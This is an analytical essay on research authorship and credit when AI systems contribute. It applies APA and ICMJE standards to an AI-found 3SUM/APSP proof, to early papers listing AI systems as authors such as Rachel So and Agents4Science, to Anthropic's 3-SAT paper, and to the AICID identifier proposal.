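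Clause (a) matters more because it limits human authors' credit to work they performed or substantially contributed to, whether a colleague, a student or a machine did the rest.

Suppose a psychologist asks 400 newly retired people every month for a year how lonely they feel. Many skip some months. A doctoral student decides how to deal with the missing answers, chooses a statistical method that follows each person over time, and writes the code. He finds that loneliness rises mainly among people whose friends were nearly all colleagues, and suggests why. The psychologist designs the study, collects the data, and writes the article. By the standards of the APA's manual, the student is the second author because he organized and conducted the analysis and interpreted the results.

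Now suppose the psychologist works with a language model instead of a student. She uploads the data and asks what happens to loneliness after retirement. The model makes the same decisions, writes the same code and suggests the same explanation, which she finds convincing and puts in the article.

| | A student does the analysis | A model does the analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who contributed substantially? | Psychologist and student | Psychologist; the model did the student's share |
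| Who approved the text? | Both | Psychologist |
| Who can answer for errors in the analysis? | Mainly the student | Psychologist, if she learns how it works |
| Who is an author? | Both | Psychologist |
| What may the psychologist take credit for? | Design, data collection, writing | Design, data collection, writing |

The psychologist is rightly the only author of the second article, because her own work easily earns authorship. But the work she may take credit for is the same in both cases. The student's share does not become hers just because nobody else can claim it. On the APA's authorship worksheet, she should not claim the points for choosing, performing and interpreting the statistical analysis.

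Readers who see only her name will assume that she analyzed the data. To comply with clause (a), she should say in the article that the model chose and ran the analysis and proposed the explanation. Otherwise she takes credit for work she didn't do, even if the journal has no policy on generative AI. The APA wrote this rule two decades before ChatGPT, but it covers this case well.

She could earn credit for the analysis by doing more of it. If she had chosen the statistical method and decided how to treat the missing months, and the model had only written the code, the important decisions would be hers. Fine and Kurdek wouldn't make a student an author for running an analysis that a supervisor had specified, and there is no reason to count a model's help as more than the student's. Reading the model's output and agreeing with it would not be enough, but she would also have a fair claim if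 she tested its method against two alternatives, found a mistake and revised the explanation.

Clause (a) works less well for responsibility, which it limits in the same way as credit. Suppose the loneliest people were the most likely to skip a month, and the analysis ignored this. The student could answer for such a mistake, but if the model made it, the psychologist could say that the analysis wasn't her work, and then nobody would be responsible. The APA's manual rules out this excuse, but Standard 8.12 alone does not. An author who uses AI in this way has to take responsibility for more than she may take credit for.

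The student might also use a model himself. If he gives it the data and hands in the results without telling the psychologist, she will probably list him as second author for decisions he never made. Clause (b) requires accurate credit, which she can't give unless she knows how he did the work. When supervisors and students discuss authorship at the start of a project, they should also discuss which tasks they may give to a model.

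### Publication credit in the draft ethics code

The APA's draft code of December 2024 would replace Standard 8.12 with a new Standard 7.14, also headed "Publication Credit." The public could comment on the draft for 90 days, until March 19, 2025, according to IAAP's *Global Developments in Ethics Relevant to Psychology*. The task force received more than 2,650 comments. According to a notice the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) published that August, the task force expected to finish reviewing them in late 2025 or early 2026 and then release another draft for comment.

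That second round seems to be late. The program for the August 2026 APA convention mentioned only the comment period that ended in March 2025. In October, the front page of APA's comment portal (APA, 2026) listed a resolution about child maltreatment but nothing on the ethics code. Standard 8.12 therefore still applies, and the task force may already have changed the wording of the 2024 draft.

| | Standard 8.12 (in force) | Standard 7.14 (2024 draft) |
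| --- | --- | --- |
| Work a psychologist may claim | Work performed or "substantially contributed" to | Work performed, or "substantial scientific or professional contributions" |
| Sharing credit | Credits reflect the relative contributions of the "individuals involved" | Psychologists receive credit "relative to their contribution" |
| Rank | Holding a position does not justify authorship | Psychologists do not use their authority to justify authorship |
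| Minor contributions | Acknowledged, for example in a footnote | Not mentioned |
| Article based on a doctoral dissertation | Student first, "except under exceptional circumstances" | Student first, unless four conditions are met |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Substantial use cited in the manuscript |

Clause (a) of the draft combines most of the present clauses (a) and (b), and keeps the advisers' duty to discuss credit with students early and throughout the project. It makes clearer that a contribution must be scientific or professional, not merely large. But the draft standard drops the sentence on acknowledging minor contributions, and its rule on sharing credit describes what psychologists receive, not what everyone involved receives. An undergraduate research assistant who spent a term entering data could no longer cite a sentence entitling her to a footnote. Standard 3.01(c)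 of the draft requires psychologists to represent authorship accurately when they use other people's work, but this would help her only if entering data counted as a kind of authorship.

Clause (b) replaces "exceptional circumstances" with a detailed test. A faculty adviser may become first author of a publication based on a student's doctoral dissertation only if:

1. the student has made no significant progress toward a publication one year after graduating;
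2. the student has given written permission after graduating;
3. the adviser's work after that year is substantial enough for a first author;
4. the publication acknowledges that it is based on the student's dissertation.

The draft would settle some disputes that the present wording leaves open. Fine and Kurdek describe a doctoral student who lost interest in the article based on his dissertation. Under the draft, his committee chair could become first author only after waiting a year and getting the student's written permission. The student could also argue that his many drafts count as significant progress. It makes sense to ask for permission only after graduation, when the adviser no longer controls the degree, but the former student may still need a letter of recommendation and so may not be entirely free to refuse.

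Clause (c) requires psychologists who substantially use generative AI "in the development of a manuscript" to cite it in the method section or another suitable place. The broader Standard 3.03(c) covers "any professional work" and requires disclosure to the extent that AI contributed substantively or affected the psychologist's professional skills or judgment. It then refers readers to Standard 7.14(d), which doesn't exist. The task force presumably meant 7.14(c).

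The psychologist who studied retirement might argue that clause (c) doesn't apply to her, since she wrote the manuscript herself and used the model only for the analysis. She couldn't argue this under 3.03(c), which is broader, because the model made a substantive contribution to her work. That standard would apply even if she had done the analysis herself and only asked a model whether to exclude some participants. She would have to disclose the model's use if its answer changed her mind, because it would have affected her judgment.

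The draft's plagiarism rule also covers AI. The current Standard 8.11 forbids psychologists from presenting "another's work or data" as their own, and a psychologist could argue that a language model isn't "another." Standard 7.16(a) of the draft removes that defense by listing generative AI among the digital sources whose material psychologists may not present as their own scientific work. If she published the model's explanation of loneliness as her own idea, she could face complaints about both plagiarism and credit.

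Disclosing the analysis would not make it correct. Standard 1.04 of the draft requires psychologists to supervise and review work they delegate, and to delegate only what the other person can be expected to do competently. Its examples are employees, supervisees, students and research teams, and its criteria for competence, "education, training, or experience," are hard to apply to a language model. The duty to review would suit the retirement study well, but the task force would need to say that it covers work delegated to AI.

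## A proof found by a model and written up by two researchers

An internal research model at the AI company Anthropic found the central proof in a computer science paper that Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT posted on October 5, 2026. The model contributed far more than the one that analyzed retirement data for the psychologist, who still designed the study, collected the data and wrote the article. The byline lists only Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who simplified, strengthened and explained the proof. They say on the first page that they did not find it.

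### The two problems and the proof

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman & Vassilevska Williams, 2026) describes faster algorithms for two well-known problems.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to zero. For the list −8, −3, 1, 4, 7 the answer is yes, because −8 + 1 + 7 = 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, so doubling the length of the list quadruples the work. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network, such as towns on a road map. The textbook method tries each town as a possible stopover for every pair, which takes about n³ steps for n towns.

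Most experts believed, without proof, that nobody could lower either exponent. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch writes that they believed this because many people had tried and failed, and because it seemed true.

The new algorithms lower the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, this would in theory save about 1 percent of the steps, but in practice it would save nothing, because such formulas leave out enormous constants. The result matters because it disproves the two beliefs, which researchers had used as evidence that many other problems were hard.

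Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into one about matrices, which are tables of numbers. A tall, thin matrix multiplied by a short, wide one gives a large square matrix, and the algorithm needs only some of its entries. In 1981 Arnold Schönhage found an identity that computes two small matrix products together, with 10 multiplications instead of 13. In 1982 Don Coppersmith applied the identity repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, in a calculation that branches like a tree. The new algorithm skips every branch that doesn't contribute to a wanted entry. Most of the analysis goes into showing that the wanted entries share enough branches for this to save time.

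### From the model's proof to the paper

An Anthropic employee had asked the model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, which were secure only if a related problem was hard. The model instead developed the new algorithm, working without human input in a session that produced 16 million tokens (words or parts of words). In September 2026 Anthropic showed the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement, offered them compensation and gave them access to the public version of Claude, its AI model.

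In a note posted a week after the paper, Vassilevska Williams described what the two of them had changed. The model had invented some parts that it could have cited, so they replaced these with known results. They removed unnecessary algebraic language, added many missing citations and tried to make the proof readable for nonexperts. They also produced a version of the model's randomized algorithm that doesn't rely on random choices.

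They also proved a new, stronger result. The model's algorithm needed to know all the wanted entries in advance, while theirs can answer requests for entries one at a time. They used it to refute certain cases of three conjectures that Jan van den Brand, Danupon Nanongkai and Thatchaphol Saranurak published in 2019. These "hinted" conjectures propose limits on how quickly a computer can multiply a matrix by a vector if it receives partial information about the vector beforehand.

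Claude helped write the paper, prepare the figures and check details. Once it was complete, Anthropic used an internal model to certify the paper's main results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The certified results include both headline algorithms but not the refutation of the hinted conjectures. For the refutation, readers depend more on the two authors, who take full responsibility for the whole paper.

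Some researchers were sad or angry that Anthropic had contacted these two and not others. Vassilevska Williams replied in the note that she and Alman had the right expertise, but that other people could also have written the paper and might have done it better. She and Alman earned authorship through their work, but Anthropic chose who had the chance to do that work, and no authorship rule covers that choice.

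### The notes of March 2023

When Vassilevska Williams read the model's proof, she recognized the approach and was angry with herself. She had been convinced for years that the hinted conjectures were false and had told many of her students how one might refute them. Her own attempt started from a different identity and failed. In 2022 and 2023 her PhD student Shyan Akmal tried several more identities, which didn't work either, and wrote up his attempts. Nobody had touched his notes since March 2023. According to Vassilevska Williams, the model used exactly this approach, with an identity from Coppersmith's 1982 paper.

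She then tested whether the notes would have been enough for a public model. She gave Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 the notes, Coppersmith's paper and the paper with the hinted conjectures, and told them to refute the conjectures without the internet. In a second prompt she asked for a fast algorithm for a problem about triangles in networks, which was already known to lead to 3SUM and APSP. She also gave both models the first task without the notes.

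| Task | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refute the conjectures, with the notes | Succeeded in 19 min 44 s (one run) | Succeeded in 27 min 1 s (one run) |
| Then solve the triangle problem | Succeeded in 30 min 44 s | Succeeded in about 45 min |
| Refute the conjectures, without the notes | Failed in all three tries | Failed in all three tries |

Vassilevska Williams concludes that the notes were useful and that she and Akmal had been about an hour of Claude's time away from the result. Neither had been using language models for research.

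These are very few runs. If the models had a 40 percent chance of success on each run without the notes, they would still fail all six runs about 5 percent of the time. If they had a 50 percent chance with the notes, they would succeed in both runs a quarter of the time. The contrast between the conditions is better evidence, since each model succeeded only in its one run with the notes. But if the notes made no difference and each model happened to succeed once in four runs, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that both successes came with the notes. A dozen more runs in each condition would take few resources and be much more convincing.

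The estimate of one hour also relies on hindsight. When Vassilevska Williams wrote the prompts, she already knew that the conjectures were false in some cases and that Coppersmith's paper contained the right identity. In 2023 she and Akmal would have had to choose that paper from many others. This objection does not apply to the comparison with and without the notes, because she gave the models the same paper and the same goal both times.

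The experiment can't show where the internal model got the idea. Nothing suggests that it had seen Akmal's notes, and Vassilevska Williams doesn't claim it had. Her results are evidence that the notes contained something valuable that the two published papers did not make obvious. They don't show how much of that value came from her original idea and how much Akmal added by testing it and writing it up.

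### Who qualifies as an author

Neither the ICMJE criteria nor Standard 8.12 formally governs theoretical computer science, but both are useful tests here. Together with the four questions, they give these results:

| | Contributed substantially? | Approved the text? | Can answer for errors? | Received credit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal Claude model | Yes: the central algorithm and proof | No | No, though it can help check the proof | Named on the first page, not in the byline |
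| Alman and Vassilevska Williams | Yes: stronger results, simpler proof, text | Yes | Yes | Authors |
| Akmal | Not to this paper; he had worked on the same approach | No sign that he did | Only for his notes | Not in the acknowledgments; named in the later note |
| Anthropic employee | Probably not: set a different task | No sign of it | Only for how the model was run | Mentioned without a name |
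| Schönhage, Coppersmith and other earlier researchers | Yes to the ideas, not to this paper | No | Only for their own work | Cited |

A person who had done what the model did would have a very strong claim to authorship. The model still doesn't meet the ICMJE requirements for approval and accountability. The paper does disclose the model's contribution, in the statement on the first page and in a section at the end that describes how the model found the algorithm and which parts of the paper came from it.

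Alman and Vassilevska Williams meet all four ICMJE criteria. Under clause (a) of Standard 8.12, they could take credit for the stronger version, the refutation of the hinted conjectures and the exposition, but not for discovering the algorithm. The statement on the first page is consistent with that limit. Without it, most readers would have assumed that two well-known experts had made the discovery themselves.

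Under the APA's manual, formulating the problem can earn authorship. But the Anthropic employee formulated a problem in cryptography, and the model solved a different one. If the employee had noticed a possible link to 3SUM and told the model to pursue it, their claim to authorship would be much stronger. The engineers who trained the model did work closer to building the apparatus, which the manual counts as a lesser task. That comparison undervalues their work, because apparatus rarely produces ideas, but they didn't direct this research either.

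Akmal's case is the hardest. He worked on the right approach more than three years before the paper appeared, but as far as anyone knows the proof did not come from his notes. Both rules give credit for contributing to a piece of research, and he did not contribute to this one by nearly doing the same research earlier. Human researchers have always faced this risk from each other. A student who spends a year on a promising method gets no credit on the paper when another group makes it work.

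If Vassilevska Williams had instead run her two prompts before Anthropic contacted her, the notes would have been part of the research. She would probably have had to invite Akmal to work on the draft under the ICMJE rules, and his place in the byline under clause (b) would have depended on how his tests and write-up compared with her original idea. The fact that a model did the last step would not have justified leaving him out. Whether the same notes justify authorship therefore depends on who ran a model first, which is harsh but consistent with both rules.

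The paper mentions in a footnote that the authors' earlier attempts failed. Its acknowledgments do not name Akmal. Its reference list includes a 2022 paper he wrote with four colleagues, but on a different question. Since he didn't help with the new paper, neither rule clearly requires more. It would still have been fairer to mention him, because readers who are told about the earlier attempts should also be told that he took part in them.

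### Whether explaining a proof is enough

Alman and Vassilevska Williams would deserve authorship for their new results even if they had not explained the model's proof. Other people will write up a model's proof without adding any mathematics. They would still be authors under the APA's manual, but under the ICMJE criteria they would have to argue that explaining why a proof works is a way of interpreting it.

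A computer can confirm that every step of a proof is correct even if no human understands why the method works, but researchers need that understanding to apply the method elsewhere. In *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) suggest that understanding and better exposition may now matter more than small improvements to the exponents. By their count, the original explanation of the matrix algorithm took about 18 pages. Another group cut it to 7, and Chan and colleagues then solved the whole 3SUM problem in about 5 by avoiding matrix multiplication.

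Their project was more than exposition, because their simpler method also gave them a new theorem. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not speed up the search for four or more numbers that add up to zero. Chan and colleagues did it for every odd count from five up, and they call this result an unintended byproduct of simplifying the proof.

But much exposition is routine, and a famous theorem doesn't make a routine contribution substantial. Someone who corrects the grammar of a model's proof and adds an introduction has done about as much as a copyeditor. A fair test is whether the writer had to understand the proof well enough to change it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams clearly pass, since they used known results to connect the model's algorithm to 3SUM and APSP, replacing the model's own way of doing so.

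Models can help with exposition too. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, disclose that they used a large group of AI agents to explore possible simplifications, and ChatGPT and Codex to refine the proof. They directed the work, judged the arguments and took responsibility for the result, so they have a good claim to be its authors. Still, Vassilevska Williams argues that people can now get credit only for how they communicate, and that credit will also shrink if models do much of the communicating.

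Readers can also give a paper's authors more credit than they claim. Nine days after Alman and Vassilevska Williams disclaimed the discovery, Karingula and Lovett wrote that the two had "established" the new algorithms, and credited them with the central idea of exploiting sparse output requests. Academics habitually credit a result to whoever wrote the paper announcing it, so there is no reason to suspect bad faith. Chan and colleagues were more accurate in writing that Anthropic found the algorithms, "as reported by" Alman and Vassilevska Williams. In Computational Complexity, Gasarch also credits Anthropic and calls the paper a writeup.

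Crediting the company removes the misunderstanding about the authors, but readers still can't tell whether Anthropic's staff or its model had the idea. Later in October, Anthropic was itself the listed author of *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), another proof by an internal model. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites that paper under the name "Claude (Anthropic)."

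### Ideas that arrive without a source

In her note, Vassilevska Williams asks who should now get credit for a discovery: the machines that combine everyone's ideas, the people who prompt them, or the people who explain the results best. She answers that credit for coming up with the research belongs to the entire field, because models draw on all of its ideas at once without tracking their sources. She has become reluctant to submit the paper to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

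Her answer fits the published sources of this proof well. The model built on Schönhage's identity and Coppersmith's use of it, and one of the papers behind the cryptographic task was by Alman and two colleagues. But credit given to a whole field does little to help a young researcher whose particular idea the model used get a job. Losing individual credit would hurt established professors much less. Shared credit could also become an excuse to stop looking for sources.

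Looking for earlier sources of a model's idea can work. In their paper, Alman and Vassilevska Williams compare skipping unneeded branches to a technique that Andreas Björklund and three colleagues published in 2010. Chan and colleagues based their simpler method on the same technique. The model may have learned the idea from the 2010 paper, adapted it from somewhere else or worked it out independently. A transcript of the session might show which papers the model mentioned, but not what it had learned in training.

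Human researchers also forget where they heard an idea, but their colleagues can ask which talks they attended and whose drafts they read. A person who never had access to an unpublished note can't have copied it. A model may have trained on most of the published literature, so if its proof resembles an old paper, the resemblance alone is weak evidence that the model used that paper.

Whoever publishes the proof must therefore look for its sources, as the ICMJE's rules on AI already require. The two authors knew the literature well enough to add many citations that the model had left out. Someone with less expertise could have published the same correct theorem, with the same Lean certificate, without crediting the people whose work it depended on.

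A confidentiality agreement makes the search harder, because the colleagues most likely to recognize an idea may not be allowed to see it before publication. They can still come forward afterwards. On November 2, 2026, the computer scientist Jesper Nederlof told Chan and colleagues about an unpublished note he had circulated to members of a workshop in 2022, which contained ideas similar to part of their method. Chan and colleagues had not used the note, but they described it in a footnote. It would be just as easy to add a line about Akmal's notes to the acknowledgments of the original paper.

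## Papers that name an AI system as author

Alman and Vassilevska Williams described the model's work on the first page of their paper but did not list the model as an author. Other researchers have listed AI systems as authors, some before journals had a rule against it.

### The first bylines

In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher in Gothenburg, had GPT-3 write a short paper about itself and listed the model as first author. When she had to state on a submission form whether all the authors consented, she asked GPT-3, which answered yes. That answer hardly counts as approval, and neither does the "I do" that Boris Steipe later got from ChatGPT.

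In December 2022, Tiffany Kung and colleagues posted a preprint on how well ChatGPT did on the US medical licensing exam, and listed ChatGPT as one of the 12 authors. When *PLOS Digital Health* published the study two months later, the byline had only the 11 people. *Nurse Education in Practice* listed ChatGPT as coauthor of an editorial by Siobhan O'Connor, then published a correction that removed ChatGPT from the byline. *Oncoscience* ran an essay on the drug rapamycin with ChatGPT as first author and Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs a drug discovery company, as second.

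All these papers also had human authors, so readers could still take complaints to a person. The bylines showed that a model had helped with the text, but not which parts it wrote or who had checked them. Readers would have learned more from a sentence in the methods section, which is roughly what journals asked for after deciding that only someone accountable can be an author.

### A scholar named Rachel So

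By 2025 most journals would have refused to list an AI system as an author, so Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal bypassed them. Their paper, *Project Rachel* (2026), describes how they invented an AI academic named Rachel So and observed how the scholarly world responded.

The name Rachel So is an anagram of "e-scholar." The people running the project could have chosen "Rachel AI-Generated," which nobody would have misunderstood, but they thought prejudice against AI would then make it harder to measure Rachel So's impact. A note in every paper introduced Rachel So as "an AI scientist" but did not name the people running the project.

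At first, a script sent each topic to ScholarQA, a system that summarizes research literature, and turned the answer into a formatted paper. Later, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 looked up references in a database and wrote the text. The papers were about ten pages long and cited only works that exist. The researchers chose topics about AI in academic life, including ghost authorship and pen names, to avoid fields such as medicine, where a mistake could hurt someone.

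Journals and preprint servers don't accept submissions from AI authors, so the researchers put the papers on an ordinary web server and created a Google Scholar profile for Rachel So. Google Scholar, which searches the web for files that look like academic papers, indexed them. The first appeared on March 11, 2025. Monperrus and colleagues say there are 13 papers but list 16 titles. They used Claude to draft parts of their own article, disclosed this in the acknowledgments and took full responsibility for the text, so readers can ask them about the discrepancy.

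Other people and systems responded to Rachel So in three ways that the researchers could document:

- On August 16, 2025, *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to review a manuscript, apparently unaware that this was an AI system. The researchers declined, and had not told the editor by the time they wrote their article.
- On August 26, a bachelor's thesis from Luleå University of Technology in Sweden cited one of the papers.
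- In November, the AI search engine Perplexity ranked Rachel So's paper on journal policies as its top source for a query about such policies.

The record is modest, and the Perplexity ranking is its weakest part because the query nearly repeated the paper's title. The researchers who created Rachel So also added to the record by citing 15 of the system's papers, and they rely on one of them as evidence of what publishers allow. If Google Scholar counts those references, it includes far more citations from the researchers than from the student.

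The invitation to review is more worrying, since an editor was ready to trust a scholar nobody had checked. But it is evidence of careless checking, not of the papers' quality. An invented human researcher with a similar list of publications might have received the same invitation.

The byline "Rachel So" was more accurate for readers who opened the papers than Monperrus's own name would have been, since a model wrote the text. But it looks like a person's name, so it was misleading in a list of references. Monperrus and colleagues concede that the student probably didn't realize Rachel So was an AI system. Three people now take responsibility for the project, but the note in each paper didn't name anyone for readers to contact.

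Monperrus and colleagues conclude that publishers should develop rules that accept AI authorship, perhaps in separate journals with their own review standards. They also argue that hiding a model's authorship is as wrong as hiding a human ghostwriter's. That argument is sound, but it requires only disclosure. The experiment gives little reason to name the model in the byline rather than state clearly that it wrote the paper.

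### A conference that required AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference that James Zou of Stanford University and colleagues held on October 22, 2025, reversed the usual rule by requiring every paper to have an AI system as its first author. People could only be coauthors. AI systems also reviewed the submissions, and human experts helped judge the most promising ones. The organizers received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48.

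Authors had to fill in a checklist on how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analyzing the results, and writing. For each stage they chose one of four levels, from at least 95 percent human to more than 95 percent AI.

The checklist was more informative than the bylines. An AI system was listed first on every paper, so readers could not tell from the byline whether an agent had done the study almost alone or a person had supplied the idea and the design. Clause (b) of the APA standard forbids listing a professor first merely for being a professor, and a rule that always lists the AI system first also ignores how much each author contributed. Still, everyone at the conference knew what the first name meant, so the bylines misled nobody there, and the human coauthors could answer questions.

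### A proof credited to Claude

A year later, Anthropic released a paper with no person in the byline. It disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had assumed in order to show that other problems are hard.

3-SAT is the problem of finding on-off settings for *n* switches that satisfy a long list of conditions, each about three of the switches. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi hypothesized that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed *c* above zero. The new algorithm needs only $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps. As *n* grows, that exponent falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, so the hypothesis is false.

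Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account that a model made the discovery on October 16 "with 14M output tokens and no human input." An OpenAI model found a similar algorithm the same day, and both companies announced their results on October 26.

Researchers don't agree on what to call the author. The paper lists Anthropic as its author, but *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) both credit "Claude (Anthropic)," like a researcher's name followed by an affiliation. Both credit the rival paper to OpenAI without naming a model. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) names only Anthropic in its title.

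"Claude (Anthropic)" is the most accurate of these names, because it shows that a model found the proof. But using it goes against the citation advice of ICMJE and APA Style. "Claude" is also the name of a family of models, so it doesn't identify the internal model that did the work.

### Who checked the proof, and who would correct it

Lean confirmed every step of Anthropic's formal proof. Someone still has to compare the theorem in the Lean file with the one in the paper, because Lean doesn't check whether they match. According to the paper, AI models wrote the Lean proof, "other instances of the same models" reviewed it, and AI models also made the comparison. Anthropic kept the theorem statement in a short file so that readers could check it, but when the company released the paper, "no person is known to have checked it."

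Volunteers have since done some of this work. Novaknown reports that Totó Busnello read the formal statement by hand but did not compare it with the paper. Carlos Toledo dealt with another gap. The Lean proof counts steps on a theoretical machine, while the paper counts them on a model of an ordinary computer, and Claude agents wrote the argument connecting the two for him.

Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI would work with Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, all experts on the hypothesis, to study its proof. Anthropic appointed no outside reviewers.

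The hypothesis is false whatever one thinks of these arrangements. Fortnow called it "toast" two days after the announcements, and by then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs. Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass found an elementary proof in November. But a new proof of the same theorem doesn't correct a mistake in the old paper.

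Suppose a graduate student finds a wrong formula in Anthropic's paper, although the Lean proof contains the correct one. She can't show the mistake by timing the algorithm. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* calculates that no algorithm of this type would save time on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than any computer could store. So she would have to persuade someone at Anthropic to read her argument. The company can correct the copy in its online repository, and it has a reputation to protect, but the byline names nobody who has agreed to answer her.

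Mathematicians usually expect more of an author. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations based on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, describes the norm that authors understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. After an important result, they also give talks and answer questions from colleagues. Nobody in this paper's byline can do that, though the 3SUM paper's two authors can.

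A repository could provide some of the missing information. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* cites a copy of Anthropic's paper hosted on Hexagon, a website for research in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Hexagon lists each work as "contributed by" a named person, with labels for whether people wrote most of the text and how much of the work a human understands. For a proof that a model found, the label on human understanding is more useful than a byline. It doesn't guarantee that the work is correct, because Hexagon does no peer review.

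### The Riemann hypothesis, "working with Claude"

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced under his own name a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. The function is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. In a four-page note dated November 20, 2026, quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026), Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude." He and Claude also formalized the proof in Lean. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that he posted it on his personal website as formal code, not as a traditional research paper.

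Alpöge announced this proof in the first person, and it is on his website. If the code turned out to prove something slightly different from the hypothesis, mathematicians would therefore expect him to explain.

The credit is less clear, because "working with Claude" would be a fair description whether Alpöge had the main idea and Claude filled in the details, or Claude had the main idea and Alpöge chose the problem, rejected several failed attempts and checked the result. Under clause (a) of Standard 8.12, a psychologist could take credit for the idea only in the first case. With the 3-SAT paper, by contrast, readers know that a model found the algorithm but not which person will answer for it.

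Anthropic had already found a way to provide both kinds of information. Earlier in 2026, it asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of the zeta function's relevant zeros are where the hypothesis places them, and Claude raised this to 67.2 percent. Two mathematicians at the company then studied and validated Claude's paper, and wrote a concise version of the proof for experts. This arrangement, which would also have suited the 3-SAT paper, gives Claude credit for the discovery and ensures that two people understand the proof well enough to discuss it.

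### An identifier for AI authors

Two of Rachel So's creators, Clément Vidal and Martin Monperrus, wrote *AICID*, the July 2026 proposal for identifiers that link AI authors to their human operators. They model the system on ORCID, which gives human researchers a 16-digit number so that databases can distinguish people with the same name. The public record for each AI Contributor Identifier, or AICID, would contain:

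- the identifier and the date of its creation;
- the agent's name and type;
- the underlying model and its version;
- the human operator, with the operator's own ORCID number;
- the agent's papers, datasets and software.

A nonprofit organization would run the registry and settle disputes about misuse. Vidal and Monperrus leave open whether AI systems should be authors at all. They argue that journals need the identifiers to enforce any policy, including a ban. They want to solve four problems, but a dishonest operator could get around each solution:

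| Problem | What AICID would do | How someone could get around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Databases don't show which authors are AI systems | Label AI authors in the data that publishers share | Publish the agent's work under a human name |
| Journals can't reliably enforce their AI policies | Let submission systems detect and reject AI authors | Leave the identifier off the submission |
| Nobody clearly answers for an AI author's mistakes | Link every agent to a person | Link it to an invented person, or to a subordinate |
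| People can create fake scholars to inflate citations or simulate agreement | Show who operates each agent | Spread the agents over several false accounts |

Leaving the identifier off is the easiest of these. If a journal rejects every submission with an AICID, an operator who declares the agent will be rejected, while one who submits the same paper under his own name may be published. In journals that ban AI authors, the system would therefore mostly catch honest operators. It makes more sense at venues that accept AI authors and can require an identifier, as Agents4Science could have done.

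It also would not stop someone from misusing a real scholar's name. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis found an AI-generated article that named him as its author without his knowledge. A forger who wants a respected name on an article has no reason to register an AI system instead.

The link to a person is the most valuable part of the proposal, but it is only as reliable as ORCID. Operators would have to log in with a valid ORCID account before registering an agent. Vidal and Monperrus acknowledge that confirming an email address can be enough to open one, and that AI identities have already obtained identifiers from systems meant for humans. Someone could therefore invent a researcher, open an account in that name and register an agent to it, so that the agent's link would lead to another fictional scholar. In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus and colleagues recommended stronger checks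 on ORCID accounts, and AICID would depend on those checks.

A real operator could misuse the system too. Vidal and Monperrus let operators decide when an updated agent counts as a new one, and suggest that operators might even ask the agent. If a laboratory's agent invented data in its papers, the laboratory could retire the agent's identifier and register almost the same agent under a new one. Anyone who looked up the operator could still find both agents, but a reader who checked only the new agent would see a clean record.

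A professor could also tell a research assistant to register the laboratory's agent with the assistant's ORCID number. If the agent then made up data, the record would point to the assistant, who might have had no say in how the professor used the agent. The registry would need to ask who directs the agent's work as well as who opened the account.

AICID would have required Anthropic to name at least one person to register the model behind the 3-SAT paper. The graduate student who found the mistake would then know whom to contact. She still wouldn't know whether that person understood the proof, because the record doesn't include that information.

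## Disclosing AI help, and the credit left to the human author

Most journals won't list a model as an author, so authors have to describe its work in a disclosure statement. Readers can then see which parts of a paper need careful checking, and they won't credit the authors with something a model did. ICMJE asks only for the tool and its purpose, while the APA also asks for the full output in its journals. Two philosophy journals and a medical journal differ even more, partly because their editors disagree about which uses of AI are acceptable.

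### What three journals require

Douglas Portmore published his guidelines for *Ethics* in 2025 as his own opinion, ahead of an official policy. As Daily Nous quotes them, they let authors use AI even for philosophical argument. An author may ask a model for objections to her view, or for replies to them, if she cites the tool. Wording borrowed from a model goes in quotation marks, as it would if a person had written it. If the model only edited her prose, she says so in the acknowledgments and gives the tool, the company and the date. Portmore reasons that authors "shouldn't take credit for what's not their own work," which is close to clause (a) of Standard 8.12.

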